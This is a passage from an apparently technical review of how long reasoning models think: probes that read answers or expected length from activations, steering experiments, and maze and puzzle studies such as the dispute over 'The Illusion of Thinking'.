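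Early answers are much less common when the task requires calculation. For example, when *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped a small ordinary model after its first step on GSM8K problems that it solved when allowed to finish, the model gave the right answer less than 5% of the time.

### Answers that are readable before the working starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer in pre-generation activations. They used five ordinary models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families and four kinds of yes-or-no question, with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Their probe direction was the mean activation before a "yes" minus the mean before a "no":

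w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The direction predicted the final answer with an AUROC of at least 0.988 when the task was to judge whether a sentence contains an anachronism or whether an action is socially acceptable. On logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most, the AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

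For the causal test, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the activations at every token after the prompt. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to w. Strong random vectors flipped up to about half the answers, as expected if the model were reduced to guessing, but w flipped more. The reasoning sometimes changed to support the new answer. For example, one steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, then called a sentence about Messi and basketball plausible.

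This shows that the direction can influence the answer, but not that an early decision normally carries through to the end. The steering also acted on the tokens where the model wrote its answer, so it may have pushed the model towards "yes" or "no" directly.

The result also did not carry over well to a reasoning model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the early signal was considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, where a probe could predict the answer with an AUROC above 0.9. Steering along the probe's direction had a negligible effect on all four tasks, including anachronisms. The model may recompute its answer as it reasons, or it may use a different representation from the one the probe found.

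Reasoning models do respond to steering on another kind of choice, whether to call a software tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted this choice from pre-generation activations in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, with AUROCs above 0.9. A baseline using only the prompt text might also do well, because the prompt lists the available tools and sometimes there are none. At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the test and the direction of the change. In most cases it also made the reasoning longer. An early leaning can therefore affect thinking length, although the extra length here may come from a conflict between the imposed choice and the prompt.

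### Misjudging a question or failing to stop

On easy recall questions, the evidence suggests that R1 doesn't need its long reasoning to find an answer. The answer is often readable from its activations at the start, and the model usually gives it when forced to respond. The excess reasoning therefore comes at least partly from how the model acts on the information it has. Hu and colleagues similarly found that models make little use of an internal signal that their current answer is correct.

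But a probe that reads the model's answer doesn't measure its difficulty estimate. R1's activations could strongly favour option B while also marking the question as one that needs a lot of checking. The difficulty estimate would then be wrong even though the model already had the answer. A second probe on the same responses, reading difficulty or expected length before the working starts, would help separate these cases. If the estimate is low and the model still writes at length, the failure is in stopping. A high estimate may itself be wrong, even when the answer appears early.

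R1's written reasoning does reflect its internal state to some extent. In the responses where the probe was confident throughout, R1 kept writing, but backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations occurred 0.020 times per step, compared with 0.045 in the other responses.

A probe may also be able to read an answer from the activations before the model has decided on it. Han and colleagues tested an ordinary model, Qwen3.5-4B, on puzzles in which it considers several named candidates. Just before the model wrote the name of a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that name 96.6% of the time, but a matching probe for the final answer scored 22.1%, close to chance. A probe for "the answer" can therefore succeed at that point because the model is about to write a name, which makes success just before an answer is written much weaker evidence of a decision. This can't explain early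 success on Qwen3-8B, where the final answer was readable before any option appeared.

Even the answer a model would give if stopped may change. In the tests by Datta and colleagues, forced answers to multiple-choice and numerical questions briefly changed and then changed back about three times per response. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) studied arithmetic and found that directly elicited answers usually settled on the correct result only near the end, although probes could read the carried digits much earlier.

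### When an early answer is only a guess

Further thinking can be worthwhile even when the first answer is probably right, because checking may catch an error. For example, R1 was asked a question about printing part of a tuple in Python. The probe initially predicted the option that follows Python 2's rules, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the choices. At step 38, R1 identified the version specified in the question as Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to a different option. Stopping when the probe's confidence reached 90% would have given the earlier option as the answer.

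The accuracy lost by stopping early gives a rough measure of how much such corrections help. On MMLU-Redux, the last two-thirds of R1's tokens accounted for about 3% of its accuracy. Whether those tokens are wasted depends on the price of tokens. Goodfire notes that continuing while confident may be rational if only accuracy counts, and a training reward that ignores length creates that situation.

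Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, argue that most late checking has little effect on the answer. They forced the model to answer after each sentence of its reasoning and found the sentence that produced the largest jump in its confidence. Gemma 4 typically reached that sentence after 13% to 23% of its tokens and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. The model family affected this position more than the difficulty of the task did. However, they excluded every response where the model could answer correctly without reasoning first. This removes many of the easy cases that produce the contrast between MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond, so the two studies do not really conflict.

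They also changed numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's working on AIME problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the jump, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. When they instead altered 20% of the numbers before the jump and cut off the later text, it stayed the same in only 61%. The later text was therefore rarely needed to reproduce an answer that the earlier text already supported. But the cut removed the part where the model checks its work, so it could not find the planted errors. Measuring how much the checking helps would require planting the same errors and letting the model continue.

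## Mazes and puzzles whose difficulty can be counted

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. Going from five disks to ten hardly changes the prompt but multiplies the minimum number of moves by 33.

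These mazes and puzzles are useful because researchers can calculate how much work a solution requires and compare that directly with how long a model thinks, without needing test results from people. But the calculation applies to only one solving procedure, and a model may use another.

### A maze model trained on search traces

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, measured required work in mazes by the number of operations that A* search needs. A* is a standard method for finding a shortest path. It keeps a list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored, and gives each cell n a score:

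f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of steps from the start to the cell, and h(n) estimates the steps left as the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* repeatedly removes the cell with the lowest score from the list and adds that cell's open neighbours. It finishes when it removes the goal from the list.

Palod and colleagues wrote each A* operation as a line of text. The line "create 17 11 c1 c3" means that A* added the cell at (17, 11), which is one step from the start and an estimated three from the goal. A "close" line means that A* took a cell off the list. In one example with no walls in the way, A* searches from (18, 11) to (15, 12), closing 8 cells and creating 17. The trace therefore has 25 operations, or 125 tokens if every word and number is one token. The plan, a four-step path, follows the trace.

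The training set had 500,000 mazes on 30-by-30 grids, all made by Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. The model had about 380 million parameters and started from random weights, so it learned only from these mazes and their traces. It wrote valid plans for 80% of 1,000 new Wilson mazes.

Palod and colleagues then gave it 100 grids with no obstacles between start and goal. It produced only 5 valid plans, and some of its traces reached the 32,000-token limit, about 250 times the length of the example above.

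### Familiar and unfamiliar mazes

In a companion paper, *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) give the correlations between the length of the model's trace and the length of the true A* trace. They also trained a second model on "Searchformer-style" mazes, which can contain loops and have randomly placed walls in 30% to 50% of cells. They tested both models on five types of maze. The table gives the Spearman correlation and the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line.

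| Training mazes | Test mazes | Pearson | Spearman | Valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Wilson | 0.40 | 0.98 | 79.9% |
| Wilson | Searchformer-style | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0% |
| Wilson | All five types | 0.01 | 0.41 | 43.4% |
| Searchformer-style | All five types | 0.20 | 0.51 | 44.7% |

On familiar mazes, the ranking of the model's traces by length almost exactly matched the ranking of the mazes by difficulty. The Pearson correlation was much lower, probably because a few extremely long traces distort a straight-line fit far more than a ranking. On Searchformer-style mazes, trace length was unrelated to difficulty.

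Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem lies from the training data, not on how much computation it needs. On this view, the good match on Wilson mazes comes from approximate recall of similar examples.

### Distance from the training data, or breakdown

The experiments show that trace length stops matching the amount of work required when mazes are unfamiliar. They do not show that length follows distance from the training data, which would require measuring that distance and finding that traces grow with it. Distance also does little to explain why lengths vary within one type of maze. The Wilson model's traces varied widely on the Searchformer-style mazes, which are presumably all about equally unfamiliar to it.

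A simpler explanation is that the model broke down. It had learned to imitate traces that end when A* closes the goal, and a model that represents the maze incorrectly may never produce that ending. The Wilson model solved none of the 1,000 Searchformer-style mazes, so the correlation of 0.02 describes only failed attempts. The long traces on empty grids also come from a test that the model nearly always failed.

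Mazes that are new to the model but still within its abilities would make a better test. Kruskal's algorithm, like Wilson's, produces mazes without loops, and the Wilson model solved 83.2% of them, slightly more than it solved of Wilson mazes. If the length of its reasoning also followed the required work on Kruskal mazes, then changing the source of the mazes would not be enough to break that link.

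Valmeekam and colleagues also varied the amount of work while keeping the type of maze the same. They trained another model on Wilson mazes whose A* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range and 72.8% of easier ones, but only 16.2% of those that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. Since the model did no worse on easier mazes of a familiar type, the failure on empty grids probably came from their layout rather than their easiness.

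In a further experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the traces so that each training maze came with the trace of some other maze, and the trace's length carried no information about the maze it was paired with. The model trained on these shuffled traces still solved 83.3% of new Wilson mazes, compared with 10.0% for a model trained without traces. The original model therefore copied its near-perfect ordering from its training text and did not need it to solve the mazes.

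Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, extend the argument to large reasoning models. They also argue that the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1 favours longer text regardless of the problem's difficulty, because it spreads the reward for a right answer evenly over all tokens. Extending the argument from mazes to large models is an inference. The maze model learned one narrow task by copying traces, whereas R1 learned from a vast range of text and then from rewards for correct answers, with no search procedure to copy.

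Valmeekam and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to their maze models. It raised the Wilson model's accuracy on familiar mazes from 79.9% to 89.6% but left it at zero on Searchformer-style mazes. They used this experiment to study accuracy and trace validity, so it does not show how reinforcement learning affects the link between trace length and the work a maze requires.

### Thinking that grows and then shrinks

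*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested large models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, two rows of n checkers swap places, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.

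The reasoning models included R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As the puzzles got larger, the models thought for longer at first. Their thinking began to get shorter near the size at which accuracy collapsed to about zero, although they were mostly far below their token limits. The drop was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude.

Estermann and Wattenhofer (2025) reported a similar pattern three months earlier in *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity*. In their puzzle, Tents, the solver places tents next to trees on a grid, and a known procedure solves it in time proportional to the number of cells. On the puzzles that R1 and o3-mini solved, token use rose roughly linearly with grid size. o3-mini's token use peaked at about 100 cells and then declined, while the other models' did not decline. No model solved a grid with more than 100 cells.

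The initial growth in reasoning length fits the idea that length follows the work a puzzle requires. Prompt length and notation can't explain this growth in the Tower of Hanoi, where the prompt hardly changes. The later fall in length doesn't fit required work, which keeps increasing, or difficulty for the model, which is already at its maximum. Models that failed nearly every time on these puzzles wrote less, although on missing-premise questions R1 wrote more where it failed more often.

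### The dispute over the puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, argued that the collapse came from the design of the experiments. One objection concerned output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, a full Tower of Hanoi solution takes

tokens ≈ 10 · (2ⁿ − 1)

plus a little formatting. Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000, so a limit of 64,000 rules out thirteen. But the models began to fail at around eight disks, which need only about 2,600.

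In the corrected version of the comment, Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, but argues that models choose to cut their answers short, citing outputs that state this. When asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models usually wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move comes early, around move 40 to 50 of 255 with eight disks. Abbreviating the list of moves would not explain a wrong move. The program is also weak evidence that a model can carry out the moves, because the recursive solution is a standard programming exercise.

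Two other studies provide evidence against output limits as the main cause. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) allowed 30,000 tokens per Tower of Hanoi solution, and no response reached the limit. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so no single answer had to be long. It still failed at about eight disks, where it also used fewer tokens per request. When two copies of the model took turns, token use stayed high as they moved disks back and forth without progress. The fall in length therefore depends partly on how the experimenter presents the task.

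Lawsen correctly objected that the original study had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible River Crossing puzzles. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They point out that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings.

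Small errors may explain much of the collapse in accuracy. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.9999, it has only a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea by asking models for the first c moves of a ten-disk tower with randomly numbered disks. Accuracy fell as c grew, in the way expected if errors accumulate. Shojaee and colleagues had found that R1 still collapsed when it always chose the most probable token. This makes the choice of token non-random, but the most probable token can still be wrong.

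This dispute is mostly about why models fail, but one of Lawsen's observations bears on how long they think. On large towers, models tend to skip the intermediate positions in their reasoning and go straight to the final list of moves. Thinking length doesn't include the answer, so some of the fall could come from models writing moves in the answer instead of in their reasoning. This can't explain o3-mini's decline on Tents, where the answer is just a filled-in grid.

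### Finding a solution and writing it out

The number of moves is only one way to measure the work a puzzle requires. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions of River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the most tokens with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, using far fewer tokens, although that solution is much longer.

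In the river-crossing puzzle, a boat that holds four lets one pair ferry the others across, one pair at a time. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 2 × 99 − 1 = 197 crossings, but they all follow one rule. With five pairs and a boat that holds three, very few moves are safe, so the solver has to search. The models' thinking length followed the effort of finding a solution rather than the number of moves in it.

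The same distinction may explain why models did well on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with about 100 moves but failed on River Crossing puzzles with 11. Lawsen notes that each Tower of Hanoi move follows from a simple rule. Shojaee and colleagues reply that an 11-crossing puzzle has few possibilities to search, and suggest that models saw few River Crossing examples in training. Their suggestion is similar to the training-distance explanation for the mazes, and just as hard to check without the training data.

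### Newer models

Later results show a steadier link between length and work. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocks World problems in which the solver digs out certain target blocks and stacks them. A program can compute the length of the shortest plan as

shortest plan = Σ 2 · depth(b) + 2 · (number of targets − 1)

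where the sum runs over the target blocks and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of b. Clearing a block takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it down. In their smallest problem with several dimensions of difficulty, one target has seven blocks on top and the other has three, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions.

When Gemini succeeded, it used about 47 thinking tokens per action of the shortest plan, or roughly 1,000 tokens for that problem. The ratio was about the same across all the problem sets. Its failures clustered at high token counts, with no sign of the early fall in length seen in 2025. Gemini may have failed because it ran out of tokens, which would be a different kind of failure from o3-mini's.

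Two of these sets also help to separate the effect of required work from that of prompt length. In one set, Gemini had to reach a single block in one of 12 equally tall towers, and the prompt listed every block in all 12. Clearing even a whole tower takes at most two actions per block, so the prompt described more than six blocks for every action in the plan. In the other set, each tower was short and held a target, so the prompt described roughly one block per action. For the same amount of work, the first kind of prompt was several times as long, yet Gemini used a similar number of thinking tokens per action, so prompt length can't have determined how long it thought.

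Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, reached a similar result with GPT-5.2 on simpler tasks, including deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros and whether a path connects two points in a network. They proved that the written reasoning for these two tasks must grow at least in proportion to the input's length. The proof assumes that only a limited amount of information from earlier text can reach the computation of any one token. If the reasoning is too short, two inputs with different answers can look identical at every step, so the model must get one of them wrong.

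The length of GPT-5.2's reasoning grew roughly linearly with input size on these tasks, and its accuracy was nearly perfect. On tasks it could do without reasoning, such as finding the largest number in a list, it used far fewer tokens and did not think longer when the input was longer. Longer prompts therefore increased its reasoning only when they also made the task require more work.

GPT-5.2 still wrote more than it needed to. With internal reasoning switched off and visible working limited to 200 words, it solved the network task almost perfectly at the largest size tested, with fewer tokens than its internal reasoning had used.

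*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles and reports that performance still collapses sharply on long Tower of Hanoi problems as errors compound.

### What unfamiliarity adds

How unfamiliar a question is depends on the data a model was trained on, so it can vary from model to model. Surface cues and required work do not vary this way, because surface cues depend only on the question's wording, and required work depends only on the question and a given procedure for solving it.

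The model trained on Searchformer-style mazes solved 56.2% of new ones, and the Wilson model solved none. Unfamiliarity raised the model difficulty of these mazes, but both models read the same text, and A* needs the same number of operations in both cases.

Rewording can also make a problem less familiar. Bohnet and colleagues rewrote their Blocks World problems as abstract operations on a graph, with no mention of blocks or tables. The shortest plans stayed the same length, but as the number of targets grew, Gemini began to fail earlier than it did with the original wording. Comparing its thinking length on matched pairs would show whether unfamiliarity adds thinking when plan length is fixed, although the effort of understanding the rewritten rules could also add some.

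For large models, the training-distance explanation has difficulty accounting for long responses to trivial arithmetic. QwQ wrote 901 tokens about 2 plus 3, though few questions can be more common in a model's training text. The explanation could still hold if such sums are rare in reasoning training, which concentrates on harder problems, because the model would then have had little training in reasoning about them. Adding trivial sums to that training, with the reward unchanged, would test this. If distance is the cause, the responses should get shorter even though the reward doesn't favor short ones.

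## Predicting thinking length before the first token

A reasoning model's activations just before its first token can be used to predict fairly well how long it will think. Sheng and colleagues showed this in June 2025 with QwQ-32B and four models distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They conclude that the models plan the length of their reasoning and allot more of it to harder questions. The prediction result is well supported, but the link to difficulty is less certain because a probe can predict length from anything in the question that tends to go with long thinking.

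### A probe for thinking length

Sheng and colleagues used MATH, a collection of competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. For each problem, they recorded activations at the start-of-thinking token, before the model generated any text. At each layer, they fitted a separate Lasso regression, with a penalty weight of 10, to predict the number of reasoning tokens from these activations. They used a random 90% of the problems for fitting and the other 10% for testing. Predicted and actual lengths correlated at 0.84 for one of the R1 distillations and above 0.8 for all five models. Predictions were better in later layers.

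A correlation of 0.84 means that a straight line accounts for about 71% of the variance in length (0.84² ≈ 0.71). Some of that must come from telling level-1 problems from level-5 problems, and some may come from ranking problems within a level. Computing the correlation separately for each level would show how well the probe ranks problems within a level, because a probe that recognised only the level would score about zero.

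The random split also doesn't control for confounds such as subject. MATH covers seven subjects, including prealgebra, geometry and precalculus, and the training and test problems have roughly the same mix of them. If a model tends to think longer about precalculus than about prealgebra, a probe that recognises the subject will predict thinking length fairly well on both sets. A probe could also use notation and prompt length in this way, if they vary with difficulty level.

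### Four vectors from the same starting point

Sheng and colleagues also looked for a direction in activation space that corresponds to harder questions. They averaged the activations at each level and subtracted the level-1 average from each of the others:

rᵢ = mᵢ − m₁, for i = 2, 3, 4, 5

where mᵢ is the mean activation vector for level i. The four vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was about 0.99 in the layer where they agreed best. The vectors also got longer from level 2 to level 5, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens that the models wrote at each level.

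Part of that similarity comes from the arithmetic, because all four vectors subtract the same m₁. Suppose the five means were unrelated points scattered around a common centre in a space with thousands of dimensions. Random directions in such a space are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between any two of the four vectors would be about

cosine ≈ τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ is the distance of m₁ from the centre and σ is the distance of the other means. If the distances are equal, the cosine is 0.5, although the levels have no direction in common. If level 1 lies ten times as far out as the rest, it is 0.99.

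That last case can't be the full explanation, because the four vectors would then have almost the same length, and Sheng and colleagues found that their lengths grow. Growing lengths and a cosine near 1 together imply that the means lie roughly along a line, and the more the lengths grow, the closer the means are to that line. If r₄ and r₅ had lengths of 3 and 4 and a cosine of 0.99, the step from level 4 to level 5 would have a cosine of 0.86 with r₄. If the lengths were 3 and 3.1, that cosine would be only 0.16, so the step would be nearly perpendicular to r₄.

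Comparing the steps between neighbouring levels (m₂ − m₁, m₃ − m₂ and so on) would be a stricter test. Successive steps share a mean with opposite signs, which lowers their cosine to about −0.5 for unrelated points, so a high cosine would be hard to dismiss as an artefact.

Even a perfectly straight line would not show that the means track difficulty, because they would also rise or fall steadily if the amount of notation in the problems increased with each level from 1 to 5.

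Sheng and colleagues offer one more link between the vectors and length. When they applied the length probe to the vectors, it mostly gave positive predictions. This was nearly guaranteed. Because the probe is linear, with weights w, the product w·rᵢ equals the average predicted length at level i minus the average predicted length at level 1, so it is positive for any probe that correctly forecasts longer thinking on harder levels. (Their formula also adds the probe's constant term, which should cancel out of a difference.)

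### What steering can and cannot settle

In their steering experiment, Sheng and colleagues used the average of the four vectors. Adding it lengthens the thinking by making the end-of-thinking token less likely, and subtracting it does the reverse. Neither changes the length of the final answer much.

In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on up to − 100. It thought for 2,253 tokens, finding the answer, −50, by several methods. With the vector subtracted, it paired the terms, got −50 and stopped after 113 tokens. On level-1 problems and a sample of 100 MMLU questions, subtracting the vector shortened the thinking considerably without harming accuracy.

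Steering shows that the vector affects thinking length, but not which property of a question normally sets that length. If the vector carried only a difficulty estimate, the loss of checking would be good evidence that the models check easy sums because they overestimate their difficulty. But the vector may act directly on stopping, which would remove the checking even if the estimate was accurate.

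The experiment also provides limited evidence about the mechanism. Sheng and colleagues measured the change in the logit at the start-of-thinking token, before the model had written anything, so the effect at later tokens is an inference. They also did not report a control with steering along random directions of the same size.

Steering may also work partly by changing how the model begins. In *Beyond the Opening* (2026), reasoning on GSM8K usually started with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First", and reasoning that began with "Okay" or "Alright" was substantially longer. The difference remained when the researchers forced the reasoning for each question to start with each of the four words, so the opening word itself affects the length. In the alternating-sum example, the long response begins with "Okay" and the short one with "First".

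One pair of responses is weak evidence, and a steered response from QwQ-32B kept its opening "Okay" but still shrank from 1,610 tokens to 418. Forcing the same opening word with and without steering would show how much of the effect depends on that word. The result also suggests that a length probe on the last layers might predict length by detecting which opening is likely, since activations there largely determine the probabilities of the next token.

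### How much the wording predicts

Sheng and colleagues do not compare their probe with a text baseline. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) make such a comparison for ordinary instruction-tuned models in *How Much is Left?*. They predicted how many tokens Llama-3.1-8B would write on each GSM8K problem, using either its activations at the end of the prompt or simple features of the text.

| Predictor | Average error, in tokens |
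|---|---|
| The same median length for every problem | 58.7 |
| Length of the prompt | 52.4 |
| Words in the prompt | 52.0 |
| Length and words together | 50.5 |
| Linear probe on activations | 42.3 |

The probe improves on the constant guess by 16.4 tokens and the text features by 8.2, so a predictor that only counts words achieves half of the probe's improvement. The other half could reflect difficulty, or aspects of the wording that word counts miss, such as how the quantities in a problem are related.

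This division may not hold for a reasoning model on MATH. GSM8K problems are all short stories about everyday quantities, so their wording varies less than that of MATH problems, which come from seven branches of mathematics. Text features might predict more on MATH because they could identify a problem's subject.

To measure how predictable length is in principle, Merzouk and colleagues also drew ten responses to each problem and predicted each response's length from the median of the other nine. The average error was 34.8 tokens. No predictor based only on the prompt can do much better, because the remaining variation comes from random token sampling. The probe closes 69% of the gap between the constant guess and this practical limit, and the text features close 34%. A similar limit would help interpret Sheng and colleagues' 0.84, since some of the variance their probe misses is probably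 chance.

A length probe can also be extremely accurate on one task for a reason that doesn't carry over to others. Merzouk and colleagues fitted a probe on a task in which the model counts down to zero from a number in the prompt, so the number determines the response's length. The probe reads the activations at every position and predicts how many tokens are left. Its average error was about 4 tokens on countdowns but 88 on GSM8K, where always guessing the median gave an error of 70. Across three models, probes fitted on synthetic counting tasks beat this baseline on another dataset in 2 of 28 cases, compared with 29 of 44 for probes fitted on natural questions.

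Other work suggests that activations can improve length predictions considerably over the prompt text alone. In *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared their activation-based predictor with several others on a benchmark that includes reasoning by R1 distillations. Averaged over models, its error was 55% lower than that of a small auxiliary model given only the prompt. A larger text model might have narrowed the gap.

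Their method also predicted the length of GPT-4 and Claude 2 responses well. The activations of those models are not public, so the predictor must have used some other model's representation of the prompt. Predicting length from activations is therefore not enough to show that a model has planned its own response. A useful control would be to predict R1's thinking length from the activations of an unrelated model that has read the same question. Only the improvement from using R1's own activations would be evidence of something specific to R1.

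*Fuel Gauge* (2026) predicts thinking length from the prompt in models that handle images as well as text. It attributes this predictability to models reasoning more deeply about harder questions, and reports that they think longer on questions they answer less accurately. But length would be just as predictable if it consistently depended on the subject or the answer format instead.

### Prompts altered to provoke overthinking

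Sheng and colleagues also tested the length probe outside mathematics, on 100 questions from AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions. They paired each question with a version altered by a technique known to make reasoning models overthink. The probe predicted substantially longer thinking for the altered versions. Sheng and colleagues suggest that a provider could use these predictions to detect overthinking before it happens.

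This comparison is better than the one between MATH levels because each pair contains the same underlying question. It shows that the forecast can respond to material the question doesn't need. To someone who wants only the original question answered, that material is a surface cue.

The added material may also give the model more work, since it has to decide whether the material matters and may then reason about it. The probe's higher prediction would then correctly reflect the larger task ahead rather than a misjudgement of the original question. The prediction may also rise simply because the altered prompt is longer.

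Adding neutral text of the same length to the same questions would help separate these explanations. If the forecast rose just as much, the probe would be responding to prompt length. If it rose only for the additions that provoke overthinking, the next step would be to tell the model to ignore them. If the forecast then stayed high while the thinking became short, that would suggest the probe reacts to how the prompt looks.

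### Difficulty without length

Two studies from 2026 try to separate the internal signals for difficulty from those for length. *Separable Representations of Task Complexity and Deliberation in Reasoning Language Models* finds that a model's activations before it starts thinking lie along a curve ordered by task complexity. The curve is U-shaped when plotted along the main directions of variation, and a non-linear probe can classify the complexity levels above chance.

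A U shape seems hard to reconcile with four vectors that have a cosine similarity of 0.99. If five levels were evenly spaced around a semicircle, the vectors from the first level to the second and fifth would be 67.5 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.38. The U may be only a slight bend, however, because a plot can exaggerate a bend by stretching a minor direction. The two studies may also use different models and definitions of complexity. Still, a straight line from easy to hard may poorly describe how models represent difficulty.

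The same study extracted a second direction, for deliberation, by contrasting prompts, then removed the components associated with following instructions and with style. Steering against the cleaned direction reduced reasoning tokens by up to 22% on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, while accuracy changed by no more than about one percentage point in most settings. The researchers found no evidence that this direction overlaps with the representation of complexity. If that holds up, a model's thinking length can change while its estimate of complexity stays the same, so being able to steer length with a direction is weak evidence that the direction represents difficulty.

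*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* uses statistical correction to separate the effect of difficulty from that of length. Its main measure is directness, which is the straight-line distance between the first and last activation vectors of the model's reasoning, divided by the length of the path between them. Directness falls with length even on a random path. After N equal steps in random directions, a walker is about √N steps from the start, so directness is about 1/√N, which is 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000. Without the correction, hard problems would therefore look less direct just because models write more about them.

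The study removes this effect by fitting

directness = β₀ + β₁ · log N + remainder

and correlating the remainder with difficulty. On competitive programming problems, the median correlation for six reasoning models changed from −0.73 to +0.41. The exact result depends on the form of the correction, and comparing only responses of similar length gave a rather different pattern across models. The reversal nevertheless shows how easily an effect of length can pass for an effect of difficulty.

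The researchers then fitted a difficulty probe to activations from the model's working. They first removed the part of both the activations and the difficulty scores that length could predict. Steering R1-Distill-Qwen-7B along the probe's direction at eight strengths left its average thinking length between about 38,300 and 40,400 tokens, with no trend. Steering along random directions had similar results. Three runs without steering differed by as much as 1,600 tokens, so most of the variation was probably noise.

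This does not contradict Sheng and colleagues, because their vector still contained whatever distinguishes long thinking from short. The correction removes the part of the difficulty signal that varies with length, which is the part most likely to determine thinking length. The result shows that models can carry a difficulty signal that has little influence on thinking length, but it does not show whether the removed part has more influence.

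### Using length as a measure of difficulty

Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DyCon*, carry the forecast on into the working. At the end of each step s, they count the tokens left before the end-of-thinking token, r, and convert the count to a score between 0 and 1:

d = (ln(1 + r) − min) / (max − min)

where min and max are the smallest and largest values of ln(1 + r) in the data. They fitted ridge regressions to the working on 600 MATH problems. The predictions accounted for 64% of the variance in the score for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 80% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Part of this task is easier than forecasting before the first token, because the text so far often reveals whether a model is starting on a problem or finishing it.

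Tu and colleagues call the score "difficulty" because harder problems usually need longer reasoning. As a check, they compared the average prediction on five mathematics benchmarks with a "ground truth" difficulty, and the two always agreed to within 0.03. But this ground truth varies between models on the same benchmark, and it appears to be the same rescaled count of remaining tokens that they fitted the probe to predict. The agreement therefore shows that the probe can forecast length on new benchmarks, but not that length measures difficulty, which the check assumes.

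Trivial arithmetic shows what can go wrong. An earlier version of QwQ-32B wrote 901 tokens about 2 plus 3. On the scale that Tu and colleagues report for QwQ-32B, where min is 0 and max is 10.394, a response with 901 tokens still to come scores

ln(902) / 10.394 ≈ 0.65

The average for GSM8K on the same scale is 0.61, so by this measure adding 2 and 3 is harder than a typical multi-step grade-school word problem. A probe that predicted 0.65 for the sum would be right about the thinking length but would overestimate the difficulty.

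Some of Tu and colleagues' evidence doesn't depend on counting tokens. After each step on level-5 problems, they asked models to rate the remaining difficulty from 1 (almost solved) to 3 (missing a key insight), and the ratings tended to fall as the models worked. This supports the idea that difficulty changes during a solution. But the scale mostly measures progress, which would also rise on a trivial sum, and it doesn't test whether questions that get longer responses are harder.

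The forecast also depends on the kind of task. The probe fitted on MATH predicted an average score of 0.64 for a set of multi-turn conversations, but the actual average was 0.48. Adding examples from that set and two others to the fitting data removed the gap. The first probe had evidently learned a relation between activations and length that was partly specific to mathematics.

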